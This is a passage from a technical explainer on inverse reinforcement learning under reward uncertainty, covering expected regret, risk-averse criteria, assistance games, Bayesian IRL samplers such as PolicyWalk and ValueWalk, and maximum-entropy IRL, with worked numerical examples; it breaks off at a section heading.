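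The engineer can at least check whether the scale matters. If one policy is optimal under every reward with positive weight, no rescaling can change the choice. Otherwise, the engineer can calculate how much the scale would have to change before another policy became better. A choice that reverses at a factor of 1.48 is fragile, because the rules in the table differ by much more than that.

### Objectives that are not linear

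The result about mean rewards holds for an engineer who wants to minimise expected regret. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains why this may be the wrong aim when uncertainty about the reward comes with a risk of disaster. The paper treats a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and infers a probability distribution over true rewards. In its main example, the designer had grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later encounters lava, about which there is no evidence. If the prior for lava's reward is symmetric around zero, the mean stays at zero, and a robot that plans using the mean reward will drive through lava whenever that is the shorter route.

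One alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 5% of rewards by weight. Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, maximises a weighted combination of the mean return and the CVaR. The engineer sets the weights, and putting all the weight on the mean is the same as planning on the mean reward. They tested BROIL on the problem of when to repair a factory machine with four stages of wear. The cost of leaving the machine unrepaired is uncertain. It is low on average but has a small chance of being very high, especially for an old machine. They sampled 2,000 reward functions from a prior and computed CVaR over the worst 1%. The policy for the mean reward never repairs the machine, while the policy that maximises only CVaR always repairs it in the last stage and sometimes in the two before that. Intermediate settings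 gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in the worst cases.

BROIL requires modest extra computation. It solves one linear programme, and Brown and colleagues report that problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop once the rewards had been sampled. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to another non-linear criterion, the entropic risk measure. The paper notes that this measure, unlike CVaR, is differentiable everywhere, which makes it convenient for gradient methods.

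In general, no averaged reward can reproduce such a policy. Suppose again that the weights are 0.4 on R1 and 0.6 on R2, and that the agent maximises its average return over the worst 40% of cases. Staying scores −1 and going scores −0.8. But if the agent decides at the start to stay with probability about 0.45 and otherwise go, its expected return is slightly above zero under either reward. Under any single reward, this mixture's expected return lies between those of staying and going, so it can never be better than both.

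Risk aversion also makes the added constant matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if one of two actions scores zero under every reward, a cautious agent will choose it unless the other is better under all of them. In the two-state target, if we measure returns relative to staying, then staying scores 0 under both rewards, while going scores 1.82 under R1 and −1.8 under R2. An agent that judges each action by its lower score, and has to choose one or the other, will stay. If we measure returns relative to going, the same agent will go.

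Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the robot's initial state, the average features seen in training, and the total reward available across all trajectories. The training average worked best in their experiment. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test environments and expect the best choice to depend on the situation. Brown and colleagues suggest the demonstrator's own return as a reference point. In their grid world, the most cautious policy by that measure avoids a type of cell that the demonstrator never entered, while the most cautious policy by absolute return takes a shortcut through one such cell. The reference point does not affect the mean criterion, because subtracting the demonstrator's return lowers every policy's mean score by the same amount.

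The entropy bonus of a soft-optimal agent, with weight λ, does not depend on the reward, so averaging over rewards leaves it unchanged, and the soft-optimal policy for the mean reward is still the right one. However, the scale of the mean reward now matters. For options A, B and C above, the mean values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 lead the agent to choose C 36% of the time if λ = 1 and 58% of the time if λ = 0.1. Multiplying the mean reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. An engineer who leaves out a normalising constant, or rescales the mean to simplify its formula, will therefore get a different soft-optimal policy, though the ordinary optimal policy would not change.

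### Learning the reward before acting

Both expected regret and CVaR assume that the agent must choose a policy using only the information it has now. An agent that can find out more may do much better. In the target, with weights of 0.4 on R1 and 0.6 on R2, an agent that knew the reward in advance would go under R1 and stay under R2. Its expected return would be

0.4 × 0.82 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.928,

compared with 0.2 for staying without knowing.

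Learning the reward before choosing a policy cannot lower the expected return, provided that getting the information does not itself reduce the return. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), prove that the optimal value is a convex function of the reward. It is convex because each policy's value is linear in the reward and the optimal value is the largest of these values. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the optimal values is at least as high as the optimal value for the average reward.

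The difference between 0.928 and 0.2 is 0.728, which is also the expected regret of staying, 0.4 × 1.82. The lowest achievable expected regret always equals the value of learning the true reward first. Less reliable information is worth less but can still help a lot. An agent that followed an answer that was right 80% of the time under either reward would have an expected return of 0.57.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses this quantity to choose where to collect more demonstrations. The algorithm finds the environment where the best policy's expected regret is highest, then collects an expert demonstration there. In the two-state example, the source has an expected regret of zero because staying is optimal under both R1 and R2. The target has an expected regret of 0.728, so the algorithm would collect a demonstration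 in the target, where one optimal action would show which of the two rewards is true.

In their maze experiments, an expert in a fixed maze keeps walking to the nearest of three goals, so the demonstrations contain no information about the other two. When the algorithm changed the maze between demonstrations, it recovered all three goals and most of the lava squares. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if the lowest expected regret is zero in every available environment, the posterior mean reward gives an optimal policy in each of them, so the remaining uncertainty about the reward no longer affects what the agent should do.

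Averaging can also hide differences that the agent could observe. Suppose X and Y describe two customers instead of two guesses about one expert. Option C gives each customer 0.6, but an agent that knows which customer it is serving can give each one 1. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf warn that planning on a distribution over rewards ignores such differences between tasks. Their method infers a separate reward for each task. In simulations with one 50-step demonstration per task, it improved as they added tasks, while a version that assumed a common reward slowly got worse.

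### Assistance games

An agent can keep learning about the reward while it acts. In an assistance game, a human and an agent both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The agent can learn about it from the human's instructions, corrections and behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced this model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

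Supporters of assistance games can object that averaging solves the wrong problem. The linearity proof applies to a policy whose shares of time d(s, a) are the same under every reward. If the human's later behaviour depends on the reward and the agent responds to that behaviour, those shares vary with the reward, and the mean reward is no longer enough to compare policies.

This can change what the agent should do at once. Suppose the weights are 0.6 on R1 and 0.4 on R2. For the mean reward, going returns 0.172 and staying returns −0.2, so the agent should go immediately. But going is irreversible. If the human will reveal the reward after one step, the agent can stay for that step and then do whatever is best. This has an expected return of

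0.6 × (−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.783.

Waiting is better than going at once as long as the answer arrives within ten steps. An agent that plans using the mean reward does not account for this, because it treats the mean as the true reward and leaves no room for further learning.

Risk aversion is a poor substitute for asking the designer, because a question can distinguish good unfamiliar outcomes from bad ones, while a more cautious rule avoids both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their risk-averse robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential for correcting a badly specified reward.

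The main reply is that assistance games take a lot of computation to solve. Planning on the mean reward only requires solving one ordinary MDP. In an assistance game, the agent has to plan for every belief it might form about the reward, and for what the human might do at each point. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP, which is generally much harder to solve. Even updating the beliefs can be slow. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that to compute how likely a designer was to choose a particular reward function, you need a policy for every alternative the designer could have chosen. It therefore asks the designer to choose from a small set, so that only a few policies are needed. Kleine Buening and colleagues recommend the Bayesian version of their method only for small problems, and use an approximation for larger ones.

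The agent also needs an available human, a realistic model of how that human responds, and enough time to ask, which some decisions don't allow. A wrong response model can make the agent confident in the wrong reward, just as a wrong behaviour model can in IRL.

Because of these difficulties, planning on the mean reward can be the better choice in practice, even though it is not correct when the agent will receive information about the reward. The expected regret of the mean-reward policy helps to decide whether to use it, because that regret is an upper bound on the value of any information about the reward. At the original weights of 0.4 and 0.6, an agent in the target should be willing to give up as much as 0.728 in scaled return to learn the true reward. If it would have to give up more, it should stay in s1 without asking.

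## Computing a posterior mean with Bayesian IRL

Planning on a mean reward requires a weight for every candidate reward, and Bayesian IRL derives these weights from the demonstrations. The engineer states how plausible each reward is before seeing any data, works out how probable the recorded actions would be under each one, and multiplies the two numbers. The products, rescaled to add up to 1, form the posterior distribution. Ramachandran and Amir describe this method and an algorithm for averaging over rewards when there are too many to list. The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected regret, by the linearity proof above.

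### A prior and a likelihood

The prior describes how plausible each reward function is before seeing the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir mostly use priors that treat the entries of the reward as independent draws from one distribution. An engineer with no opinion about the rewards can use a uniform distribution between −Rmax and Rmax. If most states probably have a reward near zero, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution is more suitable. For planning tasks with a few high-reward goals and many low-reward states, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range.

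The likelihood comes from the Boltzmann model. The probability that the expert plays a in state s under reward r is

P(a|s, r) = exp(αQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over the actions a′. The inverse temperature α is 1/β in the earlier notation, so a larger α means a more reliable expert. At α = 0 the expert acts at random.

The engineer multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions to get the likelihood of a whole recording. This is valid if the expert follows a fixed policy and tries to maximise return throughout, but not if the expert is still learning or sometimes tries an action just to see what happens.

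### An update by hand

Suppose the engineer considers three rewards for the two-state source: R1 = (1, −1, 0.8, 0.8), R2 = (1, 1, −1, −1) and a new one, R4 = (0, 0, 1, 1). Each has a prior probability of one third. The discount factor is 0.9, α is 0.5, and the recording shows the expert playing a1 in s1 three times.

Under R4, s2 is worth 10 and s1 is useful only for reaching s2. Leaving s1 at once returns 0.9 × 10 = 9. Playing a1 first delays the move by a step, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. An optimal expert with this reward would never play a1, but a Boltzmann expert would do so fairly often, because the delay lowers the return by only 0.9.

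| Reward | Q\* of a1 and a2 in s1 | Probability of a1 | Probability of a1 three times | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10 and 6.2 | 0.870 | 0.658 | 0.383 |
| R2 | 10 and −8 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 0.582 |
| R4 | 8.1 and 9 | 0.389 | 0.059 | 0.034 |

The equal priors cancel, so each posterior is the fourth column divided by its total, 1.717. The mean reward is therefore

0.383 × R1 + 0.582 × R2 + 0.034 × R4 ≈ (0.97, 0.20, −0.24, −0.24).

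In the target, where the effects of a1 and a2 in s1 are swapped, staying returns 0.20. Going returns 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × (−0.24) = −0.12, so the agent should stay.

It took two observations to reach this choice. On the prior alone, going returns 0.31 and staying returns 0.

| Observations of a1 | R1 | R2 | R4 | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
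| 2 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.20 |

R1 and R2 both make a1 the best action, but the Boltzmann model predicts occasional mistakes under R1 and almost none under R2, so each time the expert plays a1, R2 becomes more probable relative to R1. After 30 plays of a1, R1 has a posterior probability of 1.5%. This inference is correct for a Boltzmann expert. But if the expert is optimal and the true reward is R1, the expert will also play a1 30 times out of 30, and the engineer will become almost certain of the wrong reward.

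No recording can distinguish R1 from R3 = (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6), the shaped version of R1 introduced earlier. So if the engineer considers only these two reward functions, the posterior equals the prior no matter how many observations there are. The agent should go if the prior probability of R1 is above about 8% and stay if it is below.

The denominator of the likelihood also matters because it depends on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir write it as a constant Z and drop it in their convergence proof. Choi and Kim write out the full sum, as in the formula above. Without the denominator, R1 and R2 would tie in the example, because a1 has a Q-value of 10 under both, and the agent would then go.

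### When the assumptions decide the answer

The agent's choice depends on α, which the engineer set to 0.5. At α = 0.005, the expert is close to random and the recording contains little information, so the agent should go, as it would under the prior. At α = 2, both R1 and R2 make a1 nearly certain. Their posterior probabilities are 0.499 and 0.500, and the agent should go by a margin of 0.01. Only intermediate values of α make the posterior favour R2 enough for the agent to stay.

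One response is to infer the expert's reliability as well. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include the expert's sub-optimality in the model. However, α and the reward appear in the likelihood only as a product, so the demonstrations cannot separate them without a prior on at least one.

Independence between reward entries is a second strong assumption. If an expert demonstrating for a robot steers around one patch of gravel, an independent prior makes this no evidence about other gravel patches on the map, because each has its own reward. In the two-state example, r21 and r22 would be separate unknowns under such a prior. Since the expert never visits s2, both would by symmetry have the same posterior mean, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either action there.

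Ramachandran and Amir show how to build in a connection. In their simulated adventure games, an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. Its state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has a key, and states that differ in one fact probably have related rewards. They therefore used an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over neighbouring pairs of states, and J controls how strongly their rewards are linked. H pushes all the rewards up or down together. This prior recovered the true rewards more accurately than uniform or Gaussian priors did. A uniform prior can also favour some behaviours over others before any data arrive.

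The third assumption is that the engineer knows the source's transition probabilities, which are needed to compute Q\*. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that a2 in s1 leads back to s1. Leaving then seems impossible, so a1 is no better than a2 under R2 or R4, and its probability falls to one half under both. Under R1, a2 still lowers the return by 2, and a1 has a probability of 0.73. Three observations now give R1 a posterior probability of 0.61, and going is the better choice by a wide margin, even if the engineer's model of the target is perfect.

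One remedy, described in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024), is to put a prior on the transition probabilities too and infer them jointly with the reward. This makes the uncertainty explicit, but the engineer still cannot learn where a2 leads if nobody has recorded it.

### PolicyWalk

With three candidates, the engineer can compute every posterior by hand. If each of the four entries can take 21 values, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.1, there are 194,481 candidates, which a computer can list. An MDP with ten states and two actions has 20 entries and about 3 × 10²⁶ candidates on the same grid, too many to list.

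Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). This is a random walk designed to visit each reward, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the rewards along the walk estimates the posterior mean. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Start at a random point on the grid and find its optimal policy π.
2. Pick a neighbouring point at random as the proposed next reward.
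3. Compute the Q-values of π under the proposed reward.
4. If some action now beats the one π chooses, update π with policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
5. Divide the posterior of the proposal by that of the current reward. Move if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio, or stay and count the current reward again.

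The posterior's normalising constant cancels in step 5, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute it. PolicyWalk needs less computation than a plain random walk because of the policy in step 3. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are linear in the reward, so evaluating them is much easier than solving the MDP from scratch. When the best policy changes, it usually changes only slightly, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to find the new one.

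For example, suppose the walk is at R1 with a uniform prior, and the proposal raises r21 from 0.8 to 0.9. The value of s2 rises from 8 to 9, and the advantage of a2 in s1 goes from −3.8 to −2.9. Always playing a1 is still optimal, so step 4 changes nothing. The likelihood of three a1s falls from 0.658 to 0.531, so the walk moves with probability 0.531/0.658 ≈ 0.81.

Ramachandran and Amir use rewards that depend only on the state, partly to avoid overfitting, but the procedure is the same for r(s, a). They also prove that, with a uniform prior and N states, the walk gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps at most proportional to N² log(1/ε), provided that the largest reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They argue that this condition is harmless because rescaling the rewards afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy.

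Rescaling the rewards does not affect planning, but shrinking them with α fixed implies a less reliable expert and flattens the posterior. To keep the original posterior, the engineer must raise α in proportion to N. The bound's factor of exp(4αN Rmax/(1 − γ)) then grows exponentially with N. For two states, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, this factor is e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷. The walk may well converge much faster than the bound, but the proof does not show this.

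The experiments used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and Gaussian rewards. There were two simulated experts. One learned by trial and error but did not reach the optimal policy, and the other maximised its reward over a limited number of steps. Neither was a Boltzmann expert, so the tests included some error in the behaviour model. The posterior mean was closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's earlier IRL algorithm, and its optimal policy lost less return. In a 16-state MDP, the sampled rewards also resembled the set of true rewards that had produced the same demonstration.

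These tests used the expert's own environment. Ramachandran and Amir list the case where the learner faces different transitions as an open question.

### The mean or the peak

An alternative to the posterior mean is the MAP reward, which is the reward with the highest posterior density. Finding it is an optimisation problem and needs no sampling. Choi and Kim show that several non-Bayesian IRL algorithms amount to finding a MAP reward under particular priors and likelihoods. They also argue that the MAP reward is a better estimate than the mean, because the mean averages over the whole reward space, including infinitely many rewards that contradict the demonstrations. The optimal policy for the mean can therefore contradict them too.

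They illustrate this with five states in a row and a discount factor of 0.9. Action a1 moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while a2 always returns it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so a1 is optimal in every state. The learner observes optimal actions in every state and knows that the three middle rewards are 0, but must estimate the two end rewards, each between 0 and 1. With Gaussian priors centred on the true values, the posterior mean reward makes a2 optimal in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it makes a2 optimal in the two leftmost states. The MAP reward gives the correct policy with both priors.

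This can happen only if the posterior gives weight to rewards outside the feasible set of an optimal expert. That set is convex, so a posterior confined to it also has its mean there, and the expert's policy is optimal for that mean.

A Boltzmann likelihood never confines the posterior in this way, because it gives every action some probability under every reward. Suppose the only candidates are R1 and R4, with equal priors, and the engineer has seen a1 once. R4 contradicts that observation but keeps a posterior probability of 0.31. The mean reward is about (0.69, −0.69, 0.86, 0.86). In the source, staying then returns 0.69 and leaving returns 0.71, so leaving is optimal under the mean reward even though the expert stayed. This happens whenever R4 has a weight above 0.30. A second observation of a1 reduces R4's weight to 0.17, which makes staying optimal.

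This is a fault only if the engineer doesn't believe the model. If the expert makes mistakes at the assumed rate, one action is weak evidence, and overruling it gives the highest expected return. If the expert is optimal, α is too low. Raising it concentrates the posterior on the feasible set, and the expert's action is then optimal under the posterior mean.

The five-state example is also less favorable to the mean than it looks. Choi and Kim say that the prior mean equals the true reward, but their Gaussian priors have a variance of 1 and the rewards are limited to values between 0 and 1. The priors are almost flat over that range, so their means are about 0.47 and 0.54 instead of 0.1 and 1. If the agent stays put when it would step off either end of the row, only 13% of the permitted rewards make a1 optimal everywhere. The prior mean therefore lies well outside the feasible set, although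 the prior still peaks at the true reward.

The MAP reward can also contradict the demonstrations. If R4 had a prior probability of 0.8 and R1 had 0.2, R4 would still be the MAP reward after one observation of a1. More importantly for transfer, choosing a policy by the MAP reward ignores how much the agent would lose if another candidate were correct. With all three candidates and one observation, R2 is the MAP reward, with a posterior probability of 0.44, so the agent would stay, even though the expected regret is 0.86 for staying and 0.80 for going.

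Choi and Kim compared the two estimates on grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 cells, divided into regions that each had one unknown reward weight. The learner had ten 50-step recordings. The table below shows results for a uniform prior, averaged over ten data sets. The first two columns of results give the distance from the true weights, and the last two give the return the learned policy loses in the expert's environment. Lower values are better.

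| Cells | Weights | Distance, mean | Distance, MAP | Loss, mean | Loss, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 576 | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

Under this prior, the mean is closer to the true weights every time, while MAP loses less return in three of the four cases. These results don't match the paper's statement that MAP is consistently better on both measures. With the true Gaussian prior, MAP is better in every comparison, though only slightly in distance.

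In their second test, a simulated car race with 3,150 states, the posterior mean did most clearly worse than MAP. The expert's true reward weights were 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for speed. The posterior mean estimated the speed weight at 0.32 and MAP at 0.29. The expert reached the goal in about 20 steps on average, the MAP policy in 25 and the mean policy in 33, because the car spent longer driving fast around the track. For a second expert who preferred low speed, both methods found weights that reproduced the expert's policy.

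These results are a reason to prefer MAP for imitation when data are scarce, especially as it is also faster. They do not settle the question for transfer, because every policy was tested in the environment where the expert had worked. An engineer who trusts the posterior and wants to minimise expected regret in the target environment should still use the mean. MAP approximates the mean poorly when the posterior has several separate peaks, which Ramachandran and Amir expect in IRL.

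### What the samples cost

The posterior mean takes a lot of computation because each step of the walk needs the optimal Q-values for a new reward. In Choi and Kim's grid tests, sampling took much longer to converge than their gradient method for MAP, and the difference grew with the number of weights. They give no results for the mean with 576 or 1,024 weights. Their gradient method also stores optimal policies and reuses one whenever the new reward is in the region where that policy is optimal. Reusing policies made the method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

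Successive samples are also nearly identical, because PolicyWalk moves only one grid step at a time. A million samples may contain only as much information as a few thousand independent ones. This smaller number is the effective sample size.

The engineer needs more effective samples when the decision is closer. In the three-candidate example, going beats staying by 1.82 under R1 and by 0.9 under R4, and loses by 1.8 under R2. The average difference is −0.32, with a standard deviation of 1.76, so about 120 independent samples would put the estimated difference two standard errors from zero. The number of states does not change this sample count, but it does affect how long each effective sample takes to produce.

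How and Michini (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, reduce computation by concentrating on states similar to those the expert visited. Changing the reward of a remote state hardly affects the likelihood, so an ordinary sampler accepts almost any value there and keeps moving among them. In their experiments, the method converged much faster without a loss of quality.

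That shortcut is riskier when the environment changes, because the target policy may spend most of its time in states the expert avoided, such as s2 if the agent goes there. The expert could have gone to s2 and did not, so the demonstrations contain some evidence about it. If the similarity measure treats s2 as unlike s1, a focused sampler will make little use of this evidence.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim) uses the gradient of the posterior to help the sampler propose better moves, in a model where the demonstrations may come from experts with different rewards. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) approximates the posterior with kernel density estimation, which estimates a distribution by smoothing over data points.

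### AVRIL: one optimisation instead of many samples

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) avoids sampling altogether. It focuses on hospital records, where the states are continuous, the transition probabilities are unknown, and testing a half-trained policy on patients would be unethical. In such problems, computing Q-values for one reward means training a neural network, so sampling is impractical because it would require doing this thousands of times in sequence.

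Their method, AVRIL, uses variational inference. This replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution and adjusts its parameters until it is as close as possible. One network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, and a second outputs Q-values. AVRIL trains both at once to maximise the sum of three terms:

- the log-probability of the expert's actions, given the Q-values
- minus the divergence between the reward distribution and the prior
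- λ times the log-probability, under the reward distribution, of Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) for each recorded step from s, a to s′, a′.

The first term on its own would be behavioural cloning. The last term links the two networks. In it, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) is the reward implied by the Q-values, and λ controls how strongly AVRIL penalises a mismatch. AVRIL does not have to solve an MDP inside the loop.

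Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. One task was to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator, and the other added the decision to give antibiotics. On both tasks, AVRIL had higher accuracy and average precision than behavioural cloning and four other methods that learn from recorded data alone. The learned reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense.

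They also tested AVRIL on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. With up to 15 recordings, AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level, though some dedicated imitation methods needed fewer. The researchers left out earlier Bayesian IRL methods because of their running time, so these experiments do not show how close AVRIL comes to the true posterior.

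### ValueWalk: sampling Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues returned to sampling and reversed the order of the calculation. PolicyWalk proposes a reward and then has to find its optimal Q-values. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes the Q-values and works out the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

In the two-state source, suppose ValueWalk proposes Q-values of 10 and 6.2 in s1, and 8 for both actions in s2. The rewards in s1 are then 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 and 6.2 − 0.9 × 8 = −1, and both rewards in s2 are 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8. These four subtractions give R1. ValueWalk can then compute the likelihood directly from the Q-values and the prior from the reward.

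The calculation is also easy to differentiate once a smooth function replaces the maximum, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method uses the gradient of the posterior to propose long moves that the sampler is still likely to accept.

The calculation needs a correction because equal volumes of Q-values do not correspond to equal volumes of rewards. The conversion factor is the determinant of I − γP̄, where P̄ holds the transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the optimal policy. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting it made no significant difference in practice. But in the two-state source, the factor is 0.01 where staying is optimal and 0.1 where leaving is. Omitting it would make the first group of rewards ten times as likely, relative to the second, as it is under the engineer's prior. This does little harm once the data have nearly ruled out one group,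 but it can matter with few demonstrations. The factor can also change the MAP estimate if the engineer maximizes the posterior density over Q-values instead of rewards, but the mean reward is the same either way.

Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk on small grid worlds with PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They measured seconds per effective sample.

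| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly in statistical tests on the smallest grid. With 144 states, ValueWalk's better sampler makes it 13 times as fast as PolicyWalk, and working with Q-values speeds it up another 24-fold. At these rates, the 120 effective samples from the earlier example would take PolicyWalk over eight hours and ValueWalk about a minute and a half.

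The smallest grid also shows how AVRIL's approximation can understate uncertainty. The expert walks to a goal with a reward of 10 and avoids a neighbouring cell with a reward of −30. AVRIL took 43 seconds to converge, and its distributions were so narrow that the true rewards of both cells were extremely unlikely under them. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to AVRIL's single estimate of the Q-values, which leaves out much of the uncertainty. AVRIL also rated the bad cell no lower than most others, because the expert never entered it and AVRIL did not use the transition probabilities. Planning on AVRIL's mean reward in a changed environment could therefore send an agent through that cell. Giving AVRIL the transition probabilities corrected this error, and ValueWalk would make the same error without them.

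On the three control problems, ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to reach expert level, but it took 2 to 19 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. The ValueWalk agent chose the action with the highest median Q-value instead of planning with the mean reward. This saves time in the source environment, but Q-values depend on that environment's transitions. For a target environment with different transitions, the engineer has to average the sampled rewards and plan again.

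## Choosing by maximum entropy

Maximum-entropy IRL looks for a policy that reproduces chosen statistics of the expert's behaviour and is otherwise as random as possible. It also produces a reward function, and it doesn't require the prior and many sampled rewards needed to average over a posterior. Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey introduced the method in 2008. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe its later, causal version as the most popular formulation of IRL.

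### Matching the expert's feature counts

The engineer starts with a list of features φ(s, a). For a driver, these might be the type of road and whether the driver turns left. A trajectory τ is one run through the environment, and its feature count φ(τ) is the discounted sum of the features at each step. Averaging φ(τ) over the demonstrations gives the expert's expected feature counts, μ_E.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(s, a), then the expert's expected return is w·μ_E. Any policy with the same expected counts therefore has the same expected return in the source, whatever the weights are.

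Many policies can match the same counts. In the two-state source, suppose the only feature is being in s1, and the expert spends 55% of discounted time there. An agent that tosses a coin once, then either stays in s1 forever or leaves immediately, matches this figure. So does an agent that stays with probability 0.91 at every step. The two agents behave differently, because the first will never leave s1 if it is still there after one step.

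The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution that assumes the least beyond the constraints. Entropy is the average of −log p, so it is higher when the outcomes are harder to predict. If both agents choose at random in s2, the discounted entropy of their actions totals 3.8 for the agent that tosses a coin once and 4.8 for the agent that chooses afresh at each step. Under this principle, we would therefore choose the second agent.

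When transitions are deterministic, the general solution takes a few lines. We maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) over all distributions that match the counts and add up to 1. With a multiplier w for the counts and ν for the total, the Lagrangian is

−Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + w·(Σ p(τ) φ(τ) − μ_E) + ν(Σ p(τ) − 1).

Setting its derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero gives −log p(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) + ν = 0, so

p(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w),

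where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories. The multipliers w now act as reward weights. The probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its return, and trajectories with equal returns are equally likely.

We can find w by maximizing the average log-probability of the demonstrations, w·μ_E − log Z(w). Its gradient is μ_E minus the expected counts under p, which is zero exactly when the counts match. The objective is concave, so the weights that satisfy the constraints are the maximum-likelihood weights, and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum.

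### Why random transitions need causal entropy

An agent controls its actions but not how the environment responds. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a trajectory is the entropy of the agent's actions plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with unpredictable results, which may be dangerous.

The 2008 method handled random transitions by multiplying exp(w·φ(τ)) by the probability of the transitions in τ. This also makes risky actions look too attractive. In an example that Gleave and Toyer adapt from Ziebart's thesis, an agent can reach a goal by a safe two-step path or try a one-step shortcut that ends in disaster half the time. If the reward is 10 for the goal and −100 for disaster, and γ = 0.9, the safe path returns 9 and the shortcut returns 10 or −100.

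| Trajectory | Weight before normalising | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | exp(9) = 8,103 | 0.42 |
| Shortcut, goal | ½ × exp(10) = 11,013 | 0.58 |
| Shortcut, disaster | ½ × exp(−100) | almost 0 |

The model predicts that the expert will usually take the shortcut and almost never come to harm. But an expert who takes the shortcut comes to harm half the time, and the average return is −45. The prediction is wrong because the model values an action's outcome at log Σ p(s′|s, a) exp V(s′), in which the best next state dominates, instead of at the ordinary average Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′).

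Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the original formula. They give it a clear meaning by proving that it exactly solves a related problem, which is to match the counts while staying as close as possible to the environment's own transition probabilities. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. They also interpret the result as a policy that varies over time, but this interpretation fails in the shortcut example. No policy can produce lucky shortcuts 58% of the time and almost no disasters, so an agent still cannot act out the distribution.

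Ziebart's remedy was to maximise causal entropy, the discounted sum of the action entropies, each conditioned only on what the agent knows at the time. It leaves out the entropy of the transitions, so the two kinds of entropy are the same when transitions are deterministic. A causal-entropy agent compares −45 with 9 and almost never takes the shortcut.

### The algorithm and its cost

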